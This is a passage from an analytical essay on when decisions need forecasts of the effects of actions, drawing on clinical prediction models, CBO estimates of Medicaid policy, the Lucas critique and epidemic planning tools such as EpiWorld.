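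This criticism shows that a hospital deciding whether to introduce the software faces an effect problem, because it needs to know how doctors and patients would respond, but it doesn't show that the surgeon's decision is one. The evidence on such tools is mixed. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education produce large benefits at no net cost to the government, but they call for more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had weak or no effects on students' success.

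Predictions are also less useful when the people at highest risk are not those an action would help most. Athey (2017), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, accepts that people who will almost certainly die soon should not get a new hip. But she argues that who should receive a treatment is a causal question, which may require an experiment to answer.

Liu and colleagues give an example from US unemployment insurance. A programme scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. In a 2003 study, Black and colleagues improved on the predictions of earlier models, but found that how long a person was likely to stay on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them. Better predictions of who would remain unemployed would therefore not have directed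 the services to the people who gained most from them.

An agency may still want to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more. It then needs to forecast only how people would fare without help. If its records include people who received help, a plain forecast based on those records may understate the need of similar people.

The same score can serve both kinds of decision. US judges use estimates of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. Jail largely prevents both, so this estimate gives a judge most of the forecast needed to choose between jail and release. Some courts also use the score to choose defendants for supervised release, which ranges from electronic monitoring to social services. Liu and colleagues explain that this is the right rule for reducing crime only if supervision works best on the highest-risk defendants.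 The evidence that supervision works at all is mixed.

Kleinberg later co-wrote *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023), which proves that, in a simplified model where every fact is true or false, the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. For example, a poor test score may be the best predictor that a student will drop out, but a record of absences might be more useful to a teacher deciding how to help.

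### The effects that the user already knows

The walker knows that an umbrella keeps rain off, and this is knowledge of an action's effect. If the outcome being forecast is getting wet rather than rain, the decision depends on two action-conditional forecasts, a 0% chance with the umbrella and a 30% chance without it. The knowledge about umbrellas is so ordinary that the walker doesn't notice using it, and the weather service doesn't need to supply it.

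Liu and colleagues say these decisions differ in how much causal knowledge is already in the problem statement and how much has to come from data. For the umbrella, the causal knowledge is in the list of how bad each outcome would be. For joint replacement, most of it came from earlier medical research. For the employment services, nobody knew in advance who would benefit, so a system that chose the participants well would have to forecast the effects itself.

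Decision-support software can therefore be useful without forecasting the effects of its user's actions, so the strong form of the objection is false if it is about the software. A storm warning or a forecast of how many patients will arrive on Saturday can support a good decision because the user already knows roughly what each action would do. The objection is true if it is about the whole decision, including what the user knows, but in that sense every sensible choice requires forecasting the effects of one's actions.

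It is less clear how much decision support needs only plain forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues call prediction problems common and important, but they support this with a list of examples rather than a count. One example is choosing high-risk young people for special help. As with the employment services, a plain forecast is enough here only if the people at highest risk also gain most, or if the aim is simply to help those in greatest need. A limit on AI systems' ability to make action-conditional forecasts would not affect storm warnings or demand forecasts, but it would affect any tool meant to find the people a programme would help.

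## Medicine: what happens to a patient under each treatment

Choosing between treatments usually requires knowing the effect of each one, which a plain forecast doesn't give. Suppose someone with early lung cancer has a 70% chance of living five more years with surgery and a 60% chance with radiotherapy. If half of such patients have each treatment, an accurate risk score gives a 65% chance of survival. That may help the patient plan the next few years, but not choose a treatment. The patient needs the two figures, and may still prefer radiotherapy to avoid an operation. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, note that two patients with the same forecasts may choose differently because they weigh survival and discomfort differently. They think accurate forecasts for each treatment may therefore matter most when doctors and patients decide together.

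Medical researchers call this kind of action-conditional forecast "prediction under intervention". An ordinary risk score is a plain forecast based on the assumption that doctors will act as usual, and a doctor who uses it to change a treatment decision breaks that assumption. Van Amsterdam and colleagues explain that using the score this way can lead to the wrong treatment.

### Pneumonia and asthma

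The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk came out of a 1990s project. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die, hoping to find as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home. They had records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, and used 9,847 to build the models and 4,352 to test them. The models did well on the study's main measure, with fewer than 1.5% dying among the 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive.

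But every patient in the records had been in hospital, so the 1.5% is a death rate under hospital care. A doctor who is thinking of sending someone home needs to know the death rate at home. The two rates may be close for many mild cases. Cooper and colleagues wanted careful validation, preferably in randomised trials, before anyone relied on such predictions.

The two rates were far apart for asthmatics because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the methods produced readable if-then rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

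The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Researchers usually measure this accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a weight. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, for example by retraining without asthmatics, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight and change it by hand.

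Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same patients and again found that asthma was associated with lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also associated with lower risk, and they suspected that early or aggressive care explained these associations too. They suggest deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it would give asthmatics roughly the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma, which is still too low for an asthmatic at home. Changing it requires someone to decide how much asthma raises the risk without intensive care, which can't be estimated from records of patients who nearly all received that care. Either way, someone who understands the disease has to add the missing knowledge about the effects of care.

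In slides for the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthmatics under the care they normally get, and a plain forecast is enough for that.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that checking a model's accuracy once doctors are using it can fail to catch such mistakes. The paper considers two kinds of accuracy, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients, which the AUC measures. A model is calibrated if its percentages are right, so that 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive, and likewise for every other percentage. Halving all of a model's forecasts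 would ruin its calibration but leave its discrimination unchanged.

The paper's example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients it was helping.

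The paper tells the example in words. The following figures are invented to fit it.

| Tumour | Patients | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Survivors before the model | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 60% | 60% | 300 | 300 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 40% | 20% | 200 | 100 (no longer treated) |

The model, built when everyone received radiotherapy, correctly predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. The new rule leads to 100 more deaths within six months. Yet judged by its AUC alone, the model would seem to have improved. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened from 20 points to 40, which makes patients easier to rank.

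The proof covers a simple setting in which the treatment and the outcome each have two values and patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic. Doctors used to ignore that characteristic and treated everyone or no one. The new rule treats only the group whose forecast is above some threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall when the rule is introduced. The rule does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that benefited or gives it to a group that treatment hurts. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the paper leaves more complex features and past policies to later work. In some of its simulations, harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

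A model can also look less accurate because it helps patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes software that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, so that staff can give fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose it flags 500 patients with a 40% risk and does not flag 500 others with a 10% risk. If the flagged patients then get early treatment, which nobody received before, and it cuts their risk to 15%, the number of cases falls from 250 to 125. But the AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56, and the software seems to overestimate the risk, since it predicted 40% for the flagged patients and only 15% of them developed low blood pressure. A hospital might withdraw the software because of these results.

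Retraining on newer records, a common remedy when a model drifts, can entrench a harmful rule. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After more such deaths enter the records, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for the next similar patient.

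Checking calibration can reveal that something has changed, but not whether the change helped patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 20% survive. The sepsis software also loses its calibration, but it does so by saving people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that if a model was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated while doctors use it to decide on treatment, then for each group of patients either treatment has not changed or treatment makes no difference to the outcome. For example, if 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours had still survived after losing radiotherapy, the radiotherapy could not have been helping them.

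The paper slightly overstates its result when it concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. If the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow-growing tumours, the forecasts would have stayed exactly right, and 500 patients would have avoided side effects without any loss of survival. The theorem shows that the predicted outcome hasn't changed, but patients also care about other outcomes, such as side effects.

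To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare what happens with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial that randomly chooses which groups of clinicians get access to the model. A hospital can also use data from an existing treatment trial. If a trial had assigned radiotherapy at random, the centre could have averaged survival over the patients whose assignment matched its planned rule of treating slow-growing tumours and leaving fast-growing ones untreated. With the invented figures, this gives 40% survival, against 50% for treating everyone, so the centre would have found the harm before changing anyone's care. This method assumes that doctors would follow the rule.

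Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that when cluster-randomised trials are cheap, it may be enough to build an ordinary risk model and test it in such a trial. So a tool can improve treatment without forecasting any treatment's effect, as long as a trial has shown the effect of using the tool.

### Forecasts for each treatment

Lin and colleagues searched for published methods of building models that forecast a patient's outcome under a given treatment. Of about 5,000 papers published by the end of 2019, 13 qualified. Three used treatment effects measured in experiments, and ten estimated both the patient's risk and the treatment's effect from ordinary medical records. Lin and colleagues recommend using trial results where possible, because they require fewer assumptions about confounding.

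PREDICT, a tool that helps doctors and patients decide on treatment for breast cancer, takes its estimates of treatment effects from trials. It estimates a patient's survival from her characteristics and those of her tumour, and how much a treatment would improve it. Its 2017 update, by Candido dos Reis and colleagues, is one of the 13 papers. Lin and colleagues describe the method as fitting a survival model to patients' records while holding the treatment's effect fixed at the value found in trials. If trials show that a drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter, a patient with a 20% risk would have a 15% risk with the drug, and a patient with a 4% risk would have a 3% risk. The drug would save five in 100 patients like the first and one in 100 like the second, for whom the benefit may not be worth the side effects.

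The developers tested the update on patients whose records they hadn't used to build it. According to Lin and colleagues, its predictions of deaths from causes other than breast cancer were excellent in the original data but could be too high or too low in the new data. A test like this can show whether predicted survival is right for patients who had the treatments they had, but not what the same patients would have gained from another treatment. PREDICT's estimates of that gain depend on the trials, and on the assumption that the average effect in the trials holds for the patients who now use the tool.

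A forecast of a treatment's effect can also be wrong because the starting risk is wrong. British guidelines from 2014 advise doctors to consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone whose QRISK score shows more than a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The doctor needs to know the patient's risk without statins, but some of the people in the records behind such scores started taking statins during the ten years. Suppose the true risk without statins is 20%, statins cut it by a quarter, and half of the people start taking them at once. The records will then show a risk of 17.5%. A doctor who takes a quarter off that figure will tell the patient that the risk with statins is about 13%, when it is actually 15%.

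Schulam and Saria show how to learn treatment effects from patient records alone. Their model treats a record as a sequence of measurements and treatments at irregular times. One part describes when events happen, another describes how doctors choose treatments, and a third describes how the patient's measurements change afterwards. Fitting the three parts together keeps doctors' habits from distorting the estimated effects. The user then enters a planned sequence of treatments, or none, and the third part predicts how the patient's measurements will change.

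They tested this on simulated hospital patients, for whom they knew the right answers. After 12 hours of data, the model had to predict how each patient would do over the next 12 hours without treatment. They trained it on patients whose doctors followed policy A, then on others whose doctors followed policy B or C, and did the same with an ordinary forecasting model of the same form. Policies A and B satisfied the method's assumptions, but policy C did not.

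| | Trained under A | Trained under B | Trained under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model: average change in risk score from A | – | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| Schulam and Saria's model: average change from A | – | 0.001 | 0.128 |
| Ordinary model: AUC | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.806 |
| Schulam and Saria's model: AUC | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.829 |

A patient's risk without treatment shouldn't depend on how doctors treated other patients. The new model's risk scores barely changed under policies A and B, but under policy C they changed almost as much as the ordinary model's, and the new model's ranking of patients changed even more than the ordinary model's. In a real hospital, nobody can test whether the doctors' policy is more like B or C.

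Schulam and Saria also applied the model to 428 intensive-care patients with signs of kidney failure, to predict how their creatinine, a waste product that dialysis removes, would change under different dialysis schedules. For one patient who was improving on daily dialysis, the model predicted no further improvement if dialysis had stopped early. That is plausible, but they could measure the model's error only for the treatments patients had received. Lin and colleagues call validation the most pressing problem for the whole approach. Randomised trials can help, because researchers can compare the forecast for each treatment with what happened to the people randomly assigned to it. However, most trials are too small to do this for many kinds of patient.

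### A dispute in psychiatry

In a 2025 article in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Krishnadas and colleagues argued that a prediction model that isn't causal "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". They held that psychiatrists can't act on a prediction unless the model captures how the predictors cause the outcome. The radiotherapy and asthma examples support their claim that non-causal models can do harm.

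Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reply that this is overstated. Doctors also use risk models to tell patients what to expect, and researchers use them to choose participants for trials. A model that identifies people at high risk can also guide treatment if doctors already know something that lowers the risk on average. Their example is OxMIV, which estimates the chance that someone with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. It doesn't recommend a treatment, but a clinician who sees a high score can look for causes to address, and might treat substance misuse, arrange more frequent appointments or help with unstable housing. A forecast under current care is the right one for this purpose, because the clinician wants to know who is still in danger despite the usual treatment.

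The reply is convincing when an intervention cuts everyone's risk by roughly the same proportion, because people at high risk then benefit most, as in the breast cancer calculation. It is weaker when risk doesn't predict benefit well, as with the US employment services. Whether using OxMIV prevents violence therefore depends on how well those interventions work for the people it identifies.

The two sides disagree less than the quotation suggests. Seyedsalehi and colleagues accept that a clinician choosing between no treatment, treatment A and treatment B needs causal methods. They add that the effects of psychiatric treatment are especially hard to estimate because the treatment changes over time in response to the patient's condition. A risk model can help a psychiatrist decide who needs more care, but deciding which care to give requires an action-conditional forecast.

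### Tools in use

It is unclear how many AI tools in hospitals make such forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues say that few of the prognostic models under development account for the treatments they prompt. In *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of one group of illnesses that includes multiple sclerosis, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find that AI is used mainly to read scans, diagnose patients and predict relapse or disability. Some of the models they cover predict response to treatment, but the review lists confounding by treatment as a limitation of models that use laboratory results. A model can also predict that a patient will improve on a drug without predicting whether the drug will cause the improvement. Neither source includes a count of the tools that hospitals have installed, so they support only a tentative conclusion that most clinical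 AI forecasts risk and leaves doctors to judge the effects of treatment.

Even those tools create a need for knowledge of effects once they are in use. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to tell whether a tool like the sepsis software has really become less accurate or is merely preventing what it predicts. Write D for the outcome, A for an alert, and CE(M) for the tool's effect on the share of all patients who have the outcome. The share of flagged patients who would have had it without the tool is then

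P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A)

In the sepsis example, 15% of flagged patients still fall ill. Early treatment lowers the risk by 25 points for half of all patients, so CE(M) is −12.5 points, and P(A) is 50%. The formula gives 15% + 25% = 40%, which matches the software's prediction, so the software is still as accurate as before.

In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, this measure was off by about 65% when a tool raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, while the corrected figure stayed close to the true value. The correction assumes that the tool influences doctors only through its alerts. It also requires an estimate of the treatment's effect, which relies on the usual untestable assumption that no confounder is missing. The hospital can often make that estimate once, in a separate statistical study, so the software need not be able to forecast the effects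 of treatment.

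## Public policy: how people respond when the rules change

Governments often have a formal duty to forecast the effects of their decisions, whereas a doctor can choose a treatment without writing a forecast down. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, to estimate the cost of almost every bill that a committee approves. The estimate must cover the year the bill takes effect and the next four. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation produces the official figures for tax bills.

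Federal agencies have a similar duty when they write regulations. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993 and still in force, sets its strictest requirements for regulations likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The agency must estimate the benefits and costs of its regulation and of feasible alternatives, and it should consider not regulating at all. Unless a statute requires otherwise, it should choose the option with the greatest net benefit. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on these analyses, tells agencies to compare each option with a baseline, their best estimate of how the world would look without the regulation. The 2003 version is in force because President Trump ordered the office in January 2025 to withdraw a 2023 revision. British departments follow the Treasury's Green Book, which asks them to compare a shortlist of options with "business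 as usual".

This kind of analysis is planning as well as forecasting, because the official rules require it to end with a choice of the best option. People do the analysis, and ministers can ignore the result.

### Ten million more people without insurance

In July 2025, President Trump signed Public Law 119-21, a budget law that cut taxes and reduced spending on health insurance for people with low incomes. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) forecasts that the law will increase the number of people without health insurance by 10 million in 2034. This figure is the difference between two action-conditional forecasts for 2034, one with the law and one without it. The forecast without the law is CBO's January 2025 baseline, which assumes that earlier laws take effect and expire as scheduled.

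Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CBO Health Coverage Estimates of Budget Reconciliation Law* (2025) puts the increase at 1.3 million in 2026, 5.2 million in 2027 and 8.6 million in 2029. Of the 10 million in 2034, 7.5 million come from cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and to a related programme for children. Another 2.4 million come from changes to subsidised private insurance, and 0.1 million from limits on some immigrants' access to Medicare.

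The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Extra subsidies for private insurance were due to expire at the end of 2025, and the law did not extend them. Because the baseline already included their expiry, the 10 million leaves out people who lose insurance as a result. CBO had earlier estimated that extending the subsidies would keep 4.2 million people insured in 2034. The Georgetown centre puts the total at about 15 million after adding these people and the effects of some other changes already in the baseline. Both totals can be right, because the first compares the law with letting the subsidies expire and the second compares it with extending them.

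CBO also publishes plain forecasts. Its *Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance, 2026 to 2036* projects that the number of uninsured people will grow from 30 million in 2026 to 37 million in 2036. A charity that runs free clinics can use that figure to plan, but a legislator deciding whether to repeal the law needs to know how many of the 37 million would have insurance without it.

### Who will get through the paperwork

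The largest cause of the increase is a work requirement, which on its own would add 5.3 million uninsured people in 2034. Many adults on Medicaid will have to do 80 hours a month of work or similar activities, or show that they are exempt. States have until January 2027 to introduce the requirement, so forecasters have to predict how people will behave under a rule that few have lived under. CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the regulation implementing the requirement, notes that only Arkansas and Georgia had launched such programmes before.

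According to KFF, a health-policy research organisation, Arkansas used existing data to excuse about two thirds of enrollees from reporting. About 70% of the rest neither reported enough activity nor obtained an exemption, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage. So roughly 23% of all enrollees did not comply, and some of them had medical conditions that kept them from working. A forecast based only on whether people work would have missed them.

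CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, hopes the work requirement will improve people's health by getting them into work, and cites studies that find employed people are healthier. But the agency acknowledges that healthier people are also more likely to have jobs, so we can't tell from the health of people who work what a requirement would do for those who don't. The Congressional Budget Office expected that an earlier work requirement would not change how many hours Medicaid recipients worked (reported in Axios, 2025).

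Forecasts of lost coverage vary widely. Axios' *CBO* (2023) reported an estimate of 600,000 more uninsured people under a House bill. In 2025, Democrats asked CBO to model a requirement like Georgia's, which people must meet before they can enrol, and the preliminary figure was 2.5 million. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, gives CMS's forecast for the 2026 regulation, and Manatt Health's *CMS’ Medicaid Work Requirements Rule* gives a consultancy's.

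| Policy | Forecaster | Outcome | People | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 House bill | CBO | Uninsured | 0.6 million | States would pay to keep another 0.9 million covered |
| Georgia-style requirement | CBO | Uninsured | 2.5 million | People must qualify before they enrol |
| 2025 law | CBO | Uninsured in 2034 | 5.3 million | States vary in how hard they make reporting |
| 2026 regulation | CMS | Losing Medicaid each year after 2027 | 3.2 million | 15% lose coverage, 6% of them through paperwork problems alone |
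| 2026 regulation | Manatt Health | Losing Medicaid, 2027–2034 average | 8.2 million | 40% lose coverage |

(In the CMS row, the 6% is a share of all enrollees concerned, and the other 9% fail to meet the requirement.)

Some of this spread reflects differences between the work requirements themselves, but the last two rows concern the same regulation. 80 Million's *CMS’ Medicaid Work Requirements Rule* attributes the gap between them mainly to method. In its forecast, CMS did not consider what had happened in states that tried such requirements, while CBO and Manatt treated this as the best evidence. Manatt relied largely on New Hampshire, which is not one of the two states that CMS counts as having launched a programme.

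Later data may not show which forecast of the 2025 law's effects was best, because nobody will observe Medicaid spending in 2034 without the law. CBO expected the law to cut federal Medicaid spending by $911 billion over ten years, but its February 2026 projection was only $503 billion below the old baseline, over a period one year longer. KFF's *How Has Projected Medicaid Spending and Enrollment Changed* (2026) explains that a 16% rise in spending per enrollee in 2025, mostly due to enrollees being in worse health, hid part of the law's effect.

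### Savings that depend entirely on a response

Legislators often care about effects that occur only because people react to a policy. CBO's *Estimates for Medicaid Policy Options and State Responses* (2025), written before the law passed, considers several ways to reduce federal spending on Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund jointly. The figures are in billions of dollars over ten years.

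| Option | Saved before states respond | Saved because states cut benefits and payments | Saved because states cut enrolment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a smaller share of costs for the 2010 expansion group | 516 | 142 | 202 | 860 |
| Stop states from taxing health-care providers to fund Medicaid | 0 | 408 | 472 | 880 |
| Cap spending per enrollee | 534 | 0 | 258 | 792 |

States tax hospitals and return the money to them as higher Medicaid payments, which bring in more federal money. Banning these taxes would save the federal government $880 billion only because states would have less money and so would spend less on Medicaid. The federal government would still owe the same amount for a given amount of care. CBO assumes that states would replace about half of the lost money. If the savings are proportional to the part they don't replace, the savings would fall to $704 billion if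 states replaced 60%, and to zero if they replaced everything.

State governments, hospitals and patients respond to a legislator's plans, and they may also respond to one another. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) leaves some of these responses out of its standard estimates. CBO's *Distributional Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) includes the states' reactions but not the law's effects on the whole economy, which CBO (2026) estimated separately.

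### When past records are enough

In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), the economist Jacob Marschak asked how much a policymaker needs to know about the mechanism behind the data. His examples involve a monopolist that pays a tax on each unit it sells. Suppose, with invented numbers, the firm can sell q units at a price of 100 − q, each unit costs 20 to make, and the tax is t. Its profit is (80 − t − q)q, which is highest when q = (80 − t)/2.

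| Tax per unit | Units sold | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 350 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 |
| 30 | 25 | 750 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 |
| 50 | 15 | 750 |

If the government has already tried taxes of 10, 20 and 30, it can draw a curve through the three revenues and make a good forecast for 40. It doesn't need to know anything about the firm's customers or costs, as long as it didn't set past taxes in response to something else that affected sales. If the tax has always been 10, the government has only one point. An official who assumed that sales would stay at 35 would forecast revenue of 1,400 from a tax of 40, when the true figure is 800. To do better, the official needs what Marschak called the structure, which here means the demand for the product, its cost and the firm's aim of maximizing profit.

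Knowing the structure also helps predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. If the government abolished the tax and capped the price at 50, the firm would sell 50 units, because it would earn 30 on each one and could sell no more at that price. Data on past taxes alone could not show this. Marschak argued that a policymaker should find out only as much about the structure as the decision requires, which may be very little for a familiar policy.

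### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that even a large model fitted to past data can fail when the government changes its way of making policy. The models of the time had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy at time t, such as prices and employment, and xₜ stands for outside influences, including policy. The term εₜ is a random shock. The function F gives the next state, and θ is a set of numbers, estimated from past data, that summarise how people behave. To compare policies, economists changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas wrote policy as a rule:

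xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

The numbers in λ define the rule, G turns it and the state of the economy into a policy, and ηₜ is a random departure from the rule. People make plans with the rule in mind, so if λ changes, their behaviour changes too. The correct model is therefore

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

One of Lucas's examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version with invented numbers, unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. The central bank has long aimed for 2% inflation and people expect 2%, although the actual rate varies. The records then fit the formula

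unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

so an official might conclude that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%. A single surprise year of 6% inflation would do that. But if the bank adopts 6% as its new aim, people will come to expect it and will build it into wages and prices, and unemployment will be 5% again. The 6 in the formula is θ. It is really 5 + 0.5λ, where λ is the bank's target, so it rises to 8 when the target rises to 6.

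So "6% inflation" can mean either an unexpected departure from the rule or a new rule, and the two have different effects. For the hospital's drug, a forecaster could compute P(Y | do(X)) by replacing the doctors' rule for giving it and leaving every other rule unchanged. Lucas's objection is that a forecaster cannot assume people's observed habits will stay the same when policy changes. The forecaster has to model the aims and expectations that produced those habits, which are hard to measure.

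Lucas accepted that the existing models might forecast well in the short term, but he held that this success had nothing to do with their value for comparing policies. This strong claim depends on how much people notice a policy change. In *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003), Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argue that a model fitted to past data can still be useful for a change too small and ordinary to make people think the rule has changed.

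### Forecasts behind interest rates

Central banks face this problem because a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have most of its effect on inflation. Their published forecasts therefore assume a path for future rates. The Bank of England has long published forecasts based on the path that financial markets expect, while Norway's central bank publishes its own planned path. At the US Federal Reserve, each policymaker submits a forecast based on the interest rates they consider appropriate.

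A single forecast of this kind shows whether the assumed path would bring inflation to its target. To choose between paths, the bank needs a forecast for each, and it has to avoid confounding. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, much as doctors give drugs to sicker patients, so simple analyses of past data often make higher rates seem to cause inflation, which economists call the price puzzle. Similarly, a statistical model asked for a forecast in which rates fall by two points may predict a recession, because banks usually cut rates that far in recessions. To estimate what a cut would do, economists often study the part of past rate decisions that nobody expected, which is close to ηₜ in Lucas's notation.

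### Comparing epidemic scenarios

In an epidemic, both the government's measures and people's fear of the disease change how it spreads. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which researchers in the United States set up in December 2020, asked several teams to make projections months ahead under the same assumptions, then combined their projections into one. A typical round had four scenarios, made by combining two possibilities for one factor with two for another. Sometimes one factor was a decision, as in a round that compared vaccinating children aged 5 to 11 with not vaccinating them, each with and without a new variant.

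Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*, checked nearly 1.8 million national and state projections. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single team's, and its ranges contained the actual outcome about as often as they should. This is a good record for forecasts over several months, but the estimated effect of a decision such as vaccinating children remains untested, because only one of the two futures, with or without vaccination, happened.

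### Giving language models an epidemic to practise on

Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, argue that forecasting an epidemic well does not by itself make a model useful for policy. They propose models in which the true state of the epidemic is hidden, measures work mainly by changing behaviour, and those measures also affect the data. They cite a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% didn't. In their own simulation, misreporting of this kind led the health authority to overestimate compliance and act too weakly or too late, so the epidemic took longer to control.

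A second paper, *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that uses such a model. The system's simulator learns from data how infections and hospitalisations in each US state develop under different measures. A language model reads official protocols and estimates of how fast the disease is spreading, then proposes measures such as masks or closures. The simulator forecasts their results, and another component turns what went wrong in earlier simulations into short lessons for the language model. EpiWorld is a planner because it proposes measures with the goal of reducing hospitalisations, although its designers intend officials to make the final decision.

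On US data from the Omicron wave of COVID-19, EpiWorld's policies reduced simulated hospitalisations over eight weeks by 59.3% compared with the measures that states had used. The best of three older planning methods reduced them by 37.5%. In the simulation, there were 406 hospitalisations per 100,000 people under the historical measures and 1,544 with no measures, so a 59.3% reduction would leave about 165. On artificial COVID-19 and influenza data, EpiWorld's reductions were 22.0% and 33.0%.

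A planner can do well in its own simulator by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. To check for this, the researchers ran the policies for the artificial COVID-19 data in the separate program that had generated the data. The reduction was 25.5%, slightly more than before, which is reassuring. No such program exists for the real epidemic, so nobody can check the most impressive figure, 59.3%, this way. States imposed measures partly because hospitals were filling up, so a simulator trained on their records may misjudge the measures' effects.

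The forecasting results are also weaker than the paper suggests. In its own table of results for the real US data, an older model called epidemia has an error of 0.310, against 0.414 for EpiWorld, yet the paper reports that EpiWorld had the smallest errors of any method in predicting peaks under unfamiliar conditions. The simulator's uncertainty ranges are also too narrow, since those that should contain 95% of outcomes contained about 68%.

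The lessons did not always carry over. Lessons learned during Omicron, when stricter measures added little, made outcomes 12.1% worse when the researchers applied them to a first wave in a population without immunity. A stronger language model did not guarantee better policies either. The researchers tried six models on the artificial COVID-19 data, and the small Qwen2.5-7B ended with the fewest hospitalisations and GPT-5 with the most.

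### Are official forecasts too crude to count?

A defender of the danger claim could reply that none of this shows the ability in dispute, because a system would need to forecast much better than this to outmanoeuvre a government. Forecasts of how many people one regulation will remove from Medicaid range from 3.2 to 8.2 million, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, titled its response to the official figures *CBO likely overestimates effects of Medicaid reforms*. EpiWorld has succeeded mostly in simulations.

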